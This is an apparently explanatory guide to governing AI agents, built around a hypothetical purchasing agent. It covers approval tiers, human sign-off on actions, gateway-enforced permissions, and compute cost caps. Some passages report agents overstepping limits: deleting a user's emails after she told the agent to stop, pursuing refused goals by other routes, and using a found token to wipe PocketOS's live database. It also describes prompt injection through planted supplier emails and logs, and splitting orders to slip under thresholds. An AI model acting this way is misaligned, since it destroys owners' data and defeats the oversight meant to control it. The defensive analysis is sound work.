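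A team can complete every document without anyone testing the agent. Canada's peer reviewers should have access to the model where possible, but they assess the supporting documents "without necessarily replicating the outputs". This saves time, but a reviewer who sees only the team's own results may overlook a test that the team never thought to run. The reviewer could choose a few tests and watch the agent attempt them. For a purchasing agent, one test could be to send it a supplier email with a hidden instruction to order 500 toner cartridges.

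Slow approval may lead staff to use unregistered tools. Faster review would probably not end this, because the managers whom Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed saw unapproved use continue after official tools arrived. Faster review is still worthwhile, because slow approval also delays useful projects.

Suppose teams propose 120 projects a year and reviewers can fully examine 30. If every project needs a full review, the backlog reaches 90 after one year, and the last project will wait another three years. If only high-tier projects need a full review, and they make up an eighth of the total, roughly the share in the US inventory, reviewers have 15 to examine fully. They can spend the rest of their time on middle-tier projects and on checking a sample of the low-tier ones.

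Low-tier teams could approve their own projects by answering a short form, registering the use and accepting standard conditions. Canada already exempts Level I systems from peer review. Self-approval is risky if teams can choose whichever answers get them approved, so the form should ask for facts that someone can check, such as whether the system has a payment tool.

Pre-approved designs can speed up approvals in the middle tier. M-25-21 directs agencies to streamline approvals, where possible, for uses with closely related settings and substantially similar risks. A company might approve one design for assistants that search internal manuals, with fixed access and logging, and let other departments copy it. A copy that can also send email no longer matches the approved design and needs its own review.

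Time limits work best when the consequence of missing one depends on the project's tier. Under Article 60 of the EU AI Act, a provider that wants to test an Annex III system in real conditions may treat 30 days of silence from the authority as approval, unless national law rules that out. A company could do the same for low-tier projects. If the reviewer of a high-tier agent misses the deadline, the file should go to the reviewer's manager, because silence from an overworked reviewer is not evidence that the agent is safe.

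### The purchasing agent's approval record

The record below treats the purchasing agent as a high-tier system. A real record would also include names, dates and signatures. The finance director decides whether the agent goes live because purchasing staff would benefit most from the launch.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use case | Orders and pays for routine supplies: 40 orders each working day, averaging $150, with a largest routine order of $900 |
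| Tier | High, because the agent can execute transactions and deals with suppliers' systems |
| Accountable owner | Head of purchasing; the deputy stands in. Either can stop the agent |
| Main inherent risks | Wrong items; worthless orders caused by text planted in supplier pages or emails |
| Outside review | Internal audit confirmed the tier. Its one major finding was that the agent's account could add suppliers. The team removed that power, and audit retested the account |
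| Security sign-off | Approved for five tools. Attempts to add a supplier, change bank details and exceed a test cap all failed |
| Spending caps | The payment system enforces them. The finance director signs a sheet with the amounts before stage 2 |
| Stop test | A buyer revoked the agent's access in two minutes, no further orders followed, and staff cancelled all ten test orders |
| Working hours | Office hours only. A buyer checks the day's orders before leaving |
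| Stage 1: 10 working days | The agent drafts every order and a buyer places it. Pass: no more than 4 wrong drafts in 400, and none of 60 planted messages changes a draft |
| Stage 2: 20 working days | The agent places 10 orders a day, and accounts staff pay after the 24-hour cancellation period. Pass: no more than 3 wrong orders in 200, all found in time to cancel |
| Stage 3 | The agent places and pays for all routine orders. It returns to stage 2 if planted text causes an order or a cap fails |
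| Residual risk accepted | Occasional wrong orders, including some that the company cannot cancel |
| Decision | Stage 1 approved. The finance director must sign again before stages 2 and 3 |
| Refused | The team's request to start at stage 3, because it had no results from real supplier messages |
| Approval ends | After 12 months, or earlier if the model, tools or caps change |

The daily check lets the company catch a bad order while it can still cancel it. If the agent placed one at 4 p.m. on Friday and nobody looked until Monday morning, the cancellation period would have ended.

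The limit of four wrong drafts separates good agents from bad ones fairly well. An agent that gets one order in 200 wrong would pass about 95% of the time, while one that gets one in 50 wrong would pass only about 10%. The planted messages are a weaker test. Even if all 60 fail, the success rate of similar attacks could still be nearly 5%, at 95% confidence, and a determined attacker may write more effective messages.

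Stage 1 cannot rule out rare mistakes either. Even if the buyer found no errors in 400 drafts, the agent could still be getting up to about 0.75% of orders wrong, or one or two a week. To rule out more than one a month, the company would need about 2,500 error-free drafts in a row, which would take three months. Stage 2 lets the company gather evidence from live orders sooner, with only a quarter of the usual orders at risk and no payment until the chance to cancel has passed.

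## Human approval of single actions while an agent runs

When the finance director approves the purchasing agent's launch, nobody has seen the orders it will place. Action approval adds a later check, in which the agent prepares an action and a person decides whether it goes ahead. Each request takes someone's time, so a company has to choose which actions justify a request.

### Which actions should wait for a person

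IMDA recommends approval for high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, and for irreversible ones, such as making payments or permanently deleting files. It also recommends approval when an agent acts unusually, such as by choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users may add their own triggers, such as any purchase above a set amount. Stanford instead lists types of action, including spending, deletions, permission changes, messages to outsiders, publishing, software deployments and updates to official records.

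Approval rules based on action type are easy to enforce, because software can tell a payment from a search, but they can be far too broad. The purchasing agent does little except spend money, so under Stanford's rule a person would have to approve every order. A rule that covers only actions "out of the ordinary" is closer to what reviewers care about, but someone has to define what is ordinary. A money threshold is crude but easy to check, and it helps reviewers focus on the orders that could lose the most.

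A company can set different rules for different actions, such as bank transfers and outgoing emails. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a computer as a person would, recommends explicitly assigning a form of oversight to each type of high-impact action. Companies can also redesign some actions so that fewer need approval. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, advises having agents propose changes in a form that people can review and reverse. An order is less urgent to check, for example, if the supplier holds it for a day before shipping.

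### How an approval works

Telling an agent to ask first is not enough, so software outside the model has to suspend an action that needs approval until a person answers. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop.

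The software should show the approver exactly what will happen, using details from the pending action itself and not the agent's description of it. For an order, that means the item, quantity, price, supplier and delivery address. The approval covers only those details. If the supplier's price rises before the agent pays, the software should require a new approval. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) recommends this second check because the action a person approves can differ from the one the software carries out.

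An approval should also expire, because an order that made sense on Monday may duplicate someone else's by Thursday. If nobody answers a request, the action does not go ahead. IMDA recommends this default when approvers are unreachable. For office supplies, it causes little more than a late delivery. For an agent that repairs a failing network at night, the delay could be worse than a mistaken repair, so the company would need a second approver on call.

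Some tools let approvers edit an action before approving it, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), and IMDA suggests requiring a written reason for high-risk decisions. Podala Narasimha recommends recording each approval with the request that led to it and the action that followed, so an investigator can later see who approved what.

Refusing a request may not stop an agent from pursuing the same goal another way. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the practitioner could not tell whether it stayed within the intended boundary. The software should therefore be able to block the goal as well as the single attempt, for example by stopping all further orders for an item that a buyer has refused.

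### What the request should show

IMDA wants requests to be short and clear about the risk, without long logs or raw data. But a request can be too short. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a file called setup.py, which looks routine, though approving it allows any code in the file to run.

Hossain and colleagues describe a harder case. A user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Text planted in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable. The approver can spot the problem only by knowing what the user asked for and how the agent made the file.

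In a test of how much extra information helps people judge an agent's requests, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. People who saw only a short description approved 55% of the bad requests. Those who also saw the exact details of the action approved 43%, and those who saw the original instruction and a full log as well approved 33%. A fourth group saw the same facts as the third, but arranged around a sentence stating what the action would do. They approved 24%, although the sample was too small to be confident that the arrangement made the difference.

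The extra information in the best design raised the median decision time from 16 seconds with the short description to 33 seconds, and approval of legitimate requests fell from 92% to 86%. Even with the best design, people approved almost a quarter of the bad requests.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* that people missed errors in long lists of an agent's steps, but that summarising the steps could hide errors. A good approval request therefore states the action's consequence in a sentence or two and links to the records behind it.

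### Dayos, Tencent and a proposal for finance

According to a company account in IMDA's framework, the automation company Dayos leaves 60% of its IT tickets to its agent, requires an engineer's consent for 30% and bars the agent from the other 10%. Even for the automated tickets, the employee who raised the request confirms the agent's solution or disputes it. Before asking an engineer, the agent checks logs, queries connected systems and writes up the probable cause and a fix.

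The write-up saves the engineer time, but it is the agent's own account of the problem, so an engineer who reads nothing else could approve a sensible fix for the wrong fault.

Tencent, the Chinese technology company, sets defaults by type of action in CodeBuddy, a coding agent that its engineers use.

| What CodeBuddy wants to do | Default |
|---|---|
| Read files or list folders | No approval |
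| Edit files | Approval, which lasts for that session |
| Run commands | Approval, which then lasts for that project or command |
| Fetch something from the web | Approval |
| Use an outside tool | Allow, ask or deny rules, plus a trust check when the user first connects the tool's server |

Users and organisations can loosen these settings for a prototype or tighten them for a project with access to live systems. CodeBuddy also explains complicated commands in plain language, for example by stating where a database backup will go and that the original will not change.

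Several of these approvals cover more than one action. An engineer who approves one edit also approves the rest of that session's edits, and approval of a command can last indefinitely. This greatly reduces interruptions, but it works more like a general permission than approval of a single action. Tencent partly compensates by monitoring commands as they run. If a command resembles an approved one but has a suspicious addition, CodeBuddy can prompt the engineer again.

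Tencent's account, like Dayos's, gives no error rates, so neither shows how many bad actions the approvers stopped.

On 3 July 2026, the Singapore regulator MAS, financial institutions and fintech companies published a more general proposal, a white paper on Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). It proposes checkpoints that verify and record an agent's proposed action before the agent carries it out (Lim, 2026, *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents*). Fintech News Singapore reported that the framework covers how a firm authorises actions, when it brings in a human reviewer and what it records. The agents might initiate payments, submit trading orders or approve credit applications. Lim writes that firms have already applied the framework to agent-assisted payments and treasury operations. SAFR is not binding, as it is neither regulatory guidance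 nor a supervisory expectation (Baker McKenzie, 2026, *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions*).

### Whether people look before they approve

The main objection to action approval is that people click "yes" without looking. Much of the evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which originally asked before every file change and command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026.

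A high acceptance rate proves little by itself, because most of the requests were probably safe. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

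Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers might also have been more careful on their own projects. Still, they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual.

People did better in studies where judging requests was their whole task. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action accepted 40% of the unauthorised ones, while Anthropic's testers approved 86% of dangerous commands. The studies used different people and different actions, so the gap could have several causes. One likely cause is that Yan's participants saw bad requests no more than a few minutes apart, while Anthropic's testers saw a single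 one among many routine prompts. A buyer approving office supplies is in much the same position as Anthropic's testers.

Reviewers may miss errors without realizing it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced an error that the supplied tests did not detect. Participants failed to fix 43 of 71 such errors, and rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of those 43 cases. They were reviewing finished code, which is harder than checking an order, but the result is a good reason not to rely on approvers' own opinion of how carefully they check.

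Many people eventually turn off approval requests. New Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The share rises to over 40% with experience, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so some of them may be watching its work instead of approving each step. Watching can work for code, which a developer can usually restore, but it helps little once a payment has gone out.

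*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request did not make the action's effect clear. Some reports involved both problems.

### Making approvals more reliable

Asking for approval less often, and about more important things, may lead users to review requests more carefully. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval but only 3% of its requests for single actions. They may reject plans because they want something different, not because they see a danger, but they do seem to read them.

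Fewer requests do not guarantee better decisions. In another of Yan's groups, people set their own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 11, but people still approved 67% of the unauthorised actions they were asked about. In this group, 61% approved a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had requested, compared with 32% of the people who were asked about every action.

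Part of the gap may arise because anyone who chose "never" for spending was not asked about the lounge pass. But even counting those automatic refusals, the group blocked fewer unauthorised actions overall. The session took only about 11 minutes, so the study could not show how fewer requests would affect someone who has been approving orders for months.

A company can also track its approvers' rejection rates and response times, as IMDA recommends. Very fast approvals are a useful warning of careless review. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Slow answers are weaker evidence of care, because an approver may have left the request open while doing something else. Hossain and colleagues found that people reading a full log took longer than those reading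 the better-arranged version and approved somewhat more bad requests.

Rejection rates are hard to interpret when an agent is usually right. If one order in 200 is wrong, an approver who checks everything perfectly will reject only 0.5% of orders, and one who checks nothing will reject none, so it could take months to tell them apart. Rejection rates are more useful for showing that an agent has gotten worse, which may be a reason to revise its tier.

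Planting harmless but wrong requests, as Hsu and colleagues suggest, measures attention more directly and may also keep people alert, though perhaps not for long. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The study was small, but its results suggest that occasional, unpredictable tests would work better than one large exercise each year. The company should also vary the errors, or approvers will learn to recognise the tests.

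With automated pre-screening, software reviews every action and people see only the ones it can't clear. Claude Code's auto mode first allows actions on a fixed list of safe ones, such as reading files. A language model quickly checks the rest, and any action it flags gets a slower second check. The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence the result. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

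In the experiment with planted commands, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%. The testers caught only six of those it missed, so having them approve every request as well would have raised the total to just under 90% while interrupting them each time. Testers who saw only a few doubtful requests might have caught more of the commands that auto mode missed, but the experiment did not test that.

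Auto mode did less well in an earlier evaluation, missing 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the user wanted. In these missed cases, it usually detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as agreed to by the user, for example by treating a request to tidy up some code as permission to overwrite the project's history. It wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026 but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

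Pre-screening also depends on good records. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from. It caught 86% of violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 64% when some of the agent's activity went unrecorded. They suggest sending cases with incomplete evidence to a person, which seems a better use of an approver's time than confirming what software has already established.

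Managers can help by changing the overseer's job. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that prolonged use of automation wears down the skills overseers need. They recommend rotating staff, training them to recognise fatigue and deliberately adding some friction. Their position paper doesn't test these measures, but rotation is easy to try. A buyer who still places some orders by hand will also know better what toner should cost.

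### The purchasing agent's thresholds

Approving all 40 of the agent's daily orders would take a buyer 80 minutes, at two minutes each. With a $500 approval threshold, the buyer would review only 5% of orders, or two a day, which would take about four minutes. Because the largest routine order is $900, those two orders would total between $1,000 and $1,800, or 17% to 30% of the $6,000 the agent spends daily.

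A rough calculation can show whether $500 is sensible. Suppose checking an order takes two minutes of a buyer's time, which costs $1.50, one order in 200 is wrong, and a wrong order loses its full price. Checking then pays for itself on orders above $300 if the buyer catches every mistake, or above $600 if the buyer catches half. If most orders can be cancelled, the loss is smaller, which justifies a somewhat higher threshold.

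A request might look like this:

| Item | What the buyer sees |
|---|---|
| Proposed order | 12 toner cartridges at $58 each, $696 in total |
| Reason for asking | Above $500 |
| Usual order | 8 cartridges at $55 each |
| Stock | 3 left; the office uses about 10 a month |
| Other orders from this supplier in the past seven days | $310 |
| Outside text that may have influenced the order | A supplier email promoting packs of 12 |
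| If nobody answers by 4 p.m. | The software cancels the request |

The buyer could approve the order, reject it or cut it to the usual eight cartridges. The email is worth showing because it may explain why the order is larger than usual.

An $1,800 purchase needs approval, but an agent can make it without approval by splitting it into four $450 orders, each below the threshold. The agent might do this without intending to evade the rule. A planted message could tell it to order in small batches, or it could try smaller orders after a buyer refuses the large one.

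The company can close most of this gap by setting a threshold for the agent's total spending with each supplier over the past seven days. Suppose the threshold is $1,000 and the agent has bought nothing else from the supplier in that time. The first two orders go through, but the third would bring the total to $1,350, so it waits for approval. The buyer sees all three together and may still be able to cancel the first two. A rolling window works better here than a calendar week, which would let the agent place two of the orders on Friday and two on Monday without the total ever exceeding $900.

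The total should include only orders that nobody has approved. Otherwise, a $900 order that the buyer approved on Monday would make a $150 order on Tuesday wait for approval too. A main supplier that normally receives $5,000 a week needs a higher threshold, or requests would pile up again. However, a split purchase of $1,800 could then pass unnoticed. Four $450 orders from different suppliers would also go unnoticed. Adding up orders by item as well as by supplier would catch many of these cases.

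Small, useless orders for different items from different suppliers could still stay below every approval threshold. To limit these, the company needs a spending cap, which blocks further orders instead of asking a buyer to approve them.

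## Permissions enforced outside the model

A permission is a hard limit only if software outside the model checks every route to the protected system, and the agent cannot change that software or its settings. If the ordering tool refuses unknown suppliers but the agent can also use a web browser with a saved company card, the supplier limit is not hard, because the agent can still buy from those suppliers through the browser.

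Software outside the model can check its actions because the model only names a tool and its inputs, and other software carries out the call. The Amazon Web Services blog post *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* recommends putting controls at that point and treating the model as untrusted.

### How one order reaches the supplier

Suppose the purchasing agent wants three boxes of paper at $40 each. With a gateway, a program that sits between the agent and its tools, the order could go through these steps:

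1. The agent's software asks the gateway which tools are available. The gateway lists only the ones this agent may use, so the model never sees the tool for adding suppliers.
2. The model produces a request with the ordering tool's name, the supplier, item, quantity, price and delivery address.
3. The gateway reads a signed token to establish which agent is calling and for whom. The company's login system issues the token, so nothing the model writes can alter it.
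4. The gateway checks that the tool is on the agent's list, in case the model has named one it was never shown.
5. It compares the details with the company's policy. The supplier must be on the approved list, for example, and an order above $500 waits for a buyer.
6. It forwards the order with a credential that the model never sees.
7. The ordering system applies its own rules to the agent's account, then places the order. Both systems log the result.

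The gateway has to check the details because a permitted tool can still do harm. Podala Narasimha gives the example of a tool that sets how many copies of a service run. Setting the number to three may be routine, but setting it to zero shuts the service down. The ordering system's own check still matters because it applies even if the agent obtains a credential and bypasses the gateway.

AWS's gateway blocks any action that no rule allows, and a rule that forbids an action overrides one that permits it. Rules can also depend on what happened earlier in a session. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a company can use such rules to require an approval before a transfer or keep a running total under a budget.

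The company must also decide what happens when a check crashes. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, let the action proceed, to avoid accidentally blocking good actions in their experiment. Podala Narasimha's sample rule blocks the action, which is the safer choice for payments and deletions.

People can also write the rules wrongly. In one of AWS's examples, customers get a discount on 50 or more items unless the order contains a limited-edition product. Someone then narrows the exception to orders of more than 200 items. The extra condition looks stricter, but an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets a discount that it would not have received under the old rule. AWS provides software that compares the two versions and can show that the new one permits more.

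### Why a written instruction is weaker

*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls rules in an agent's prompt "Pretty Please" policies and advises against relying on them where a hard mechanism is available.

In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) gave three models 200 tasks designed to get them to use a forbidden tool. Each model had a written list of the tools it could use. One still chose a forbidden tool in 4% of tasks, another in 11.5% and the third in 37%. When a gateway hid the forbidden tools, the rate fell to zero because the models could no longer choose them. The models were fairly small and had to pick a tool every time, so a stronger model that was free to decline would probably choose forbidden tools less often.

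An agent can also lose an instruction. When a conversation grows long, the agent's software often replaces older parts with a summary, which is called compaction. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested nine rules on seven models. No model broke a rule while the full text was in view, but after one round of compaction they broke the rules in 30% of runs. For a rule against purchases above $100, the figure was 43%.

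Company-specific rules weakened most, because models tend to refuse things like disclosing a social security number even without a reminder. In a further test on three of the models, rules in a protected system message, which compaction leaves alone, did not weaken at all. Restoring the rule after each summary also reduced violations to zero. Both improvements are easy to make, but they still depend on the model obeying the rule.

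Compaction also seems to explain why an agent deleted the emails of the safety researcher who had told it to confirm before acting. Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, had tried the agent on a test inbox for weeks, Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune. Her real inbox "was too huge and triggered compaction", and the agent lost her instruction, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. If the agent's account could only read and label messages, the agent could not have deleted her emails even after losing the instruction.

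Hard checks can improve an agent's work as well as limit what it does. Reddy and colleagues tested agents on a simulated airline help desk whose booking software accepted any correctly formatted change, even one the airline's policy forbade. In 78% of failures, the final records were wrong but no tool had reported an error. After they added four checks that read the booking before allowing a change, the success rate of a small model, GPT-4o mini, rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. The more capable GPT-5.2 rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though they ran that test only once.

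Almost all of the small model's gain came from one check, which blocked 161 cancellations, all correctly. Only 5% of another check's blocks were correct. A company should therefore test its rules on ordinary work as well as on attacks.

### Choosing what an agent may do

Under least privilege, an agent usually starts with read access, and the company adds write access only when the task needs it. Read access also needs limits, because an agent that can open every file may find a password in one of them.

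The company also chooses which tools the agent can call and which outside addresses it can contact. For agents near industrial control systems, *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) suggests closing all outgoing channels once the agent has read confidential data. Podala Narasimha points out that one channel usually has to stay open, because whatever the agent reads goes to the model's provider.

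Test and live systems need separate credentials and, ideally, separate networks and data. If the same password opens both databases, naming one "test" does not protect the live one.

IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique identity, tied to a person or department and listed in a central register. Staff can then trace what the agent did, and can switch it off without locking out a colleague whose login it would otherwise share. IMDA also recommends that an agent's permissions expire after a set time or at the end of a session. This limits how long a stolen credential can be used. Keeping the credentials in the tools is better still, because the agent then has no password to leak.

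An agent should not have more authority than the person it is working for. Suppose an office assistant is allowed to spend $200 on supplies, but the purchasing agent is allowed to place orders of $900. If the gateway checks only the agent's permissions, the assistant can get a $900 chair by asking the agent for one. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem. Podala Narasimha proposes a token that identifies both the person and the agent, so the receiving system allows only what both are allowed to do.

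### Permissions by action and environment

Podala Narasimha combines several of these choices in a grid for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers. Staging is a near-copy of the live system, used for final tests.

| What the agent wants to do | Development | Staging | Live system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read data or logs | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
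| Propose a change or simulate one | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews the proposal before it takes effect |
| Make a change | Automatic | Automatic, with a notice to staff | A person must approve |
| Delete something | A person must approve | A person must approve | Blocked |

The grid lets an agent do most of its work without interruption, because it can investigate in any environment and propose a repair to the live system at any time. Deleting something needs approval even in development, which is sensible because people and agents often mistake one environment for another.

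Nobody has tested the design in operation. Podala Narasimha checked it on paper by matching ten types of threat to the controls meant to stop them and working through four imagined incidents. In one, an attacker plants a log message telling the agent to shut down a payment service. The agent that reads logs can't change anything, the gateway rejects any request to set the number of copies to zero, and the Kubernetes server would reject it too. This reasoning is plausible, but it doesn't measure how often attacks would succeed or how much the controls would slow people down. Podala Narasimha leaves those experiments to future work.

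A company copying the design would also have to extend the sample rule that blocks deletions. The rule covers two kinds of running application but not the storage volumes that hold a database, and in the best-documented case of 2026 an agent deleted a volume.

### Two deleted databases

PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental firms. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential problem during a routine job in the staging environment. Crane, the company's founder, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the firm that hosted the data. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the live database in nine seconds. The usual backups were in the same volume.

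Crane fell back on a three-month-old copy and spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data. The agent's instructions had included a rule against running destructive commands on the company's code unless the user asked for them.

Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could delete data. Crane says Railway offered no way to restrict a token. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that a token could already be limited to one project or environment, but concedes that the company had not made this option obvious.

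A token limited to staging should have prevented the deletion if staging did not share the live volume. A token that could only manage domains would have prevented it even if it did, but the three token types Abdelwahab lists differ in where they work, not in which operations they allow. A gateway with a list of approved tools would not have helped by itself, because the agent could run commands on a developer's computer and contact Railway directly. Giving the agent its own identity would not have been enough either, because it used someone else's token.

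Railway has since made deletions through its API reversible for 48 hours, as they already were on its website, and announced the change on 1 May (Railway, 2026). This protects customers who choose the wrong token, without anyone having to predict what an agent will do.

The other case involved Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online learning community DataTalks.Club. He was using Claude Code to set up a new website when the agent destroyed the live course platform, including a database with years of course data. Fortune (2026) reported that a setup mistake on a new laptop had caused the automation to mix up what was live and what was safe to delete. In an interview for Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev says the first mistake was reusing the old project's network and access server for the new one to save money.

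A separate cloud account for the new site, with no credentials for the old one, would have prevented the loss. A login that could create databases but not delete them would also have prevented it. Short-lived credentials probably would not have, because the agent was doing authorised work at the time and a fresh credential would have allowed the same deletion.

CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* repeats a Financial Times report that, in a similar case in December 2025, Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, decided to delete and re-create an environment, which interrupted a service. Amazon disputes this account, blaming a misconfigured role and saying that any developer tool could have caused the same problem. Even on Amazon's account, the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, as a spokesperson told The Stack. In its reply to the Financial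 Times, AWS said it had made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

### What fixed rules miss

A rule can check that an order goes to an approved supplier, but not whether the office needs the goods. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* reports tests in which a fixed monitor let through 2 of 156 attacks on one small model and 12 of 156 on another. All 14 came from a single task, in which the attack put false content into an action that the rules were designed to allow. Agents also sometimes find ways around restrictions, so a company should remove the underlying access, not just block the usual route.

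Narrow access can make an agent less useful, though the evidence is mixed. Uppala also gave the three models ordinary requests that their permitted tools could handle. Compared with a written list, hiding the forbidden tools raised one model's success rate from 77.9% to 82.1%, cut another's from 60.7% to 48.6% and barely changed the third's. The loss of usefulness may be larger on jobs that nobody foresaw. For example, an agent that cannot open a new supplier's website will not discover that the supplier is cheaper. Staff who keep running into such limits may also ask for broad access to save time.

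Existing identity systems are also poorly suited to agents that act for several people or pass work to other agents. IMDA notes that these systems are usually built for a single user, with permissions set in advance. Suppose a research agent that isn't allowed to spend money asks the purchasing agent for a $700 microphone. The purchasing agent is allowed to order it, so a gateway that checks only the last agent in the chain will let the order through. Uppala's gateway does not cover this situation. Until better standards exist, a company can refuse any request that doesn't carry the identity of the person who started it.

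Checks by another AI model work better than fixed rules when a decision depends on meaning. Fixed rules can't reliably determine whether an email gives away a negotiating position or whether an action is what the user intended. *From Alignment to Access Control* describes breaking such judgements into small parts that software can monitor and repeat if necessary. AWS's gateway can block an action when a model's estimate of the likelihood that a message contains an attack is too high.

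These checks make mistakes, as Claude Code's auto mode did. A company should therefore let a checking model block an action or send it to a person, but never let it allow something the fixed rules forbid. If a rule only requires checking a number or looking up a name on a list, ordinary software is cheaper and more reliable.

### The purchasing agent's permission list

The list below applies in full only from stage 3 of the launch, when the agent can both place and pay for orders.

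| Action | Rule | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Stock records, its own past orders, the purchasing mailbox and approved suppliers' websites; nothing else | Database and mail accounts, network filter |
| Order | Routine supplies from suppliers on the approved list, for delivery to the company's own addresses, in office hours | Gateway and ordering system |
| Pay | Invoices that match its own orders, to the bank account on file | Payment system |
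| Add suppliers, or change their bank details | Never | The agent's account lacks the right |
| Edit or delete past orders, invoices or logs | Never | The agent's account lacks the right |
| See passwords, create logins or start other agents | Never | The gateway holds the credentials, and the agent has no tool for the rest |
| Change its own tools, permissions, approval thresholds or caps, or approve its own requests | Never | The settings are on a system where the agent has no account |

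The head of purchasing can add suppliers to the approved list, but the agent cannot, even though it works for that department. The agent reads email from strangers, and a message from a fake supplier might lead it to place an order. The order would fail because the supplier is not on the list. The fraudster would have to persuade a person to add the fake supplier, so the company should have a second person confirm each new supplier by phoning a number found independently of the email.

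The list would not stop the agent from buying a year's worth of toner in small orders if an approved supplier persuaded it to by email. It also blocks some sensible purchases. If every approved supplier runs out of paper, the agent cannot buy any elsewhere, and a buyer has to place that order by hand.

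## Capping what an agent spends on computing

The purchasing agent can run up a large bill without ordering anything. Whenever it reads an email or chooses its next step, its software calls a language model, and the model's provider charges for the text the model takes in and produces. Providers count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and usually charge more for output.

A limit on tokens doesn't cover what an agent spends on tools. Some data services charge for every search, so looking up 50 suppliers means paying 50 fees. Agents that write or test software may also rent machines from a cloud provider, which typically keeps charging until someone switches them off, even if they are idle.

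### Why long tasks cost so much

A language model keeps nothing between calls, so at each step the agent's software normally resends the whole history of the task. If every step adds 2,000 tokens, the first call sends 2,000 and the hundredth sends 200,000. The total input over n steps is:

2,000 × n × (n + 1) / 2

This comes to 10.1 million tokens for 100 steps and 40.2 million for 200. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, the input costs about $50 for 100 steps and $201 for 200. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the cost, so each new attempt by a stuck agent costs more than the last.

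Caching makes this much cheaper. The provider stores text it has already processed and charges less when the next call repeats it. If repeated tokens cost a tenth of the normal price (also an illustrative figure), 100 steps cost about $6 and 200 steps about $22. The bill still nearly quadruples when the number of steps doubles.

Once the stored text expires, the next call is billed at full price for the whole history. Axios's *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (Mills, 2026) reports that Uber extended its cache lifetime from five minutes to an hour because its engineers often left sessions idle for longer than five minutes. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, the founder of an American infrastructure company describes an employee who spent about $10,000 in a week because of a caching mistake.

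Shortening the history also lowers costs, though Chen found that agents can lose instructions when software summarises it. Uber limits interactive sessions to 400,000 tokens even when the model can handle a million. If that limit applies to the history sent with each call, the input for one call costs at most $2 at the price above, instead of $5.

### Runaway bills and company budgets

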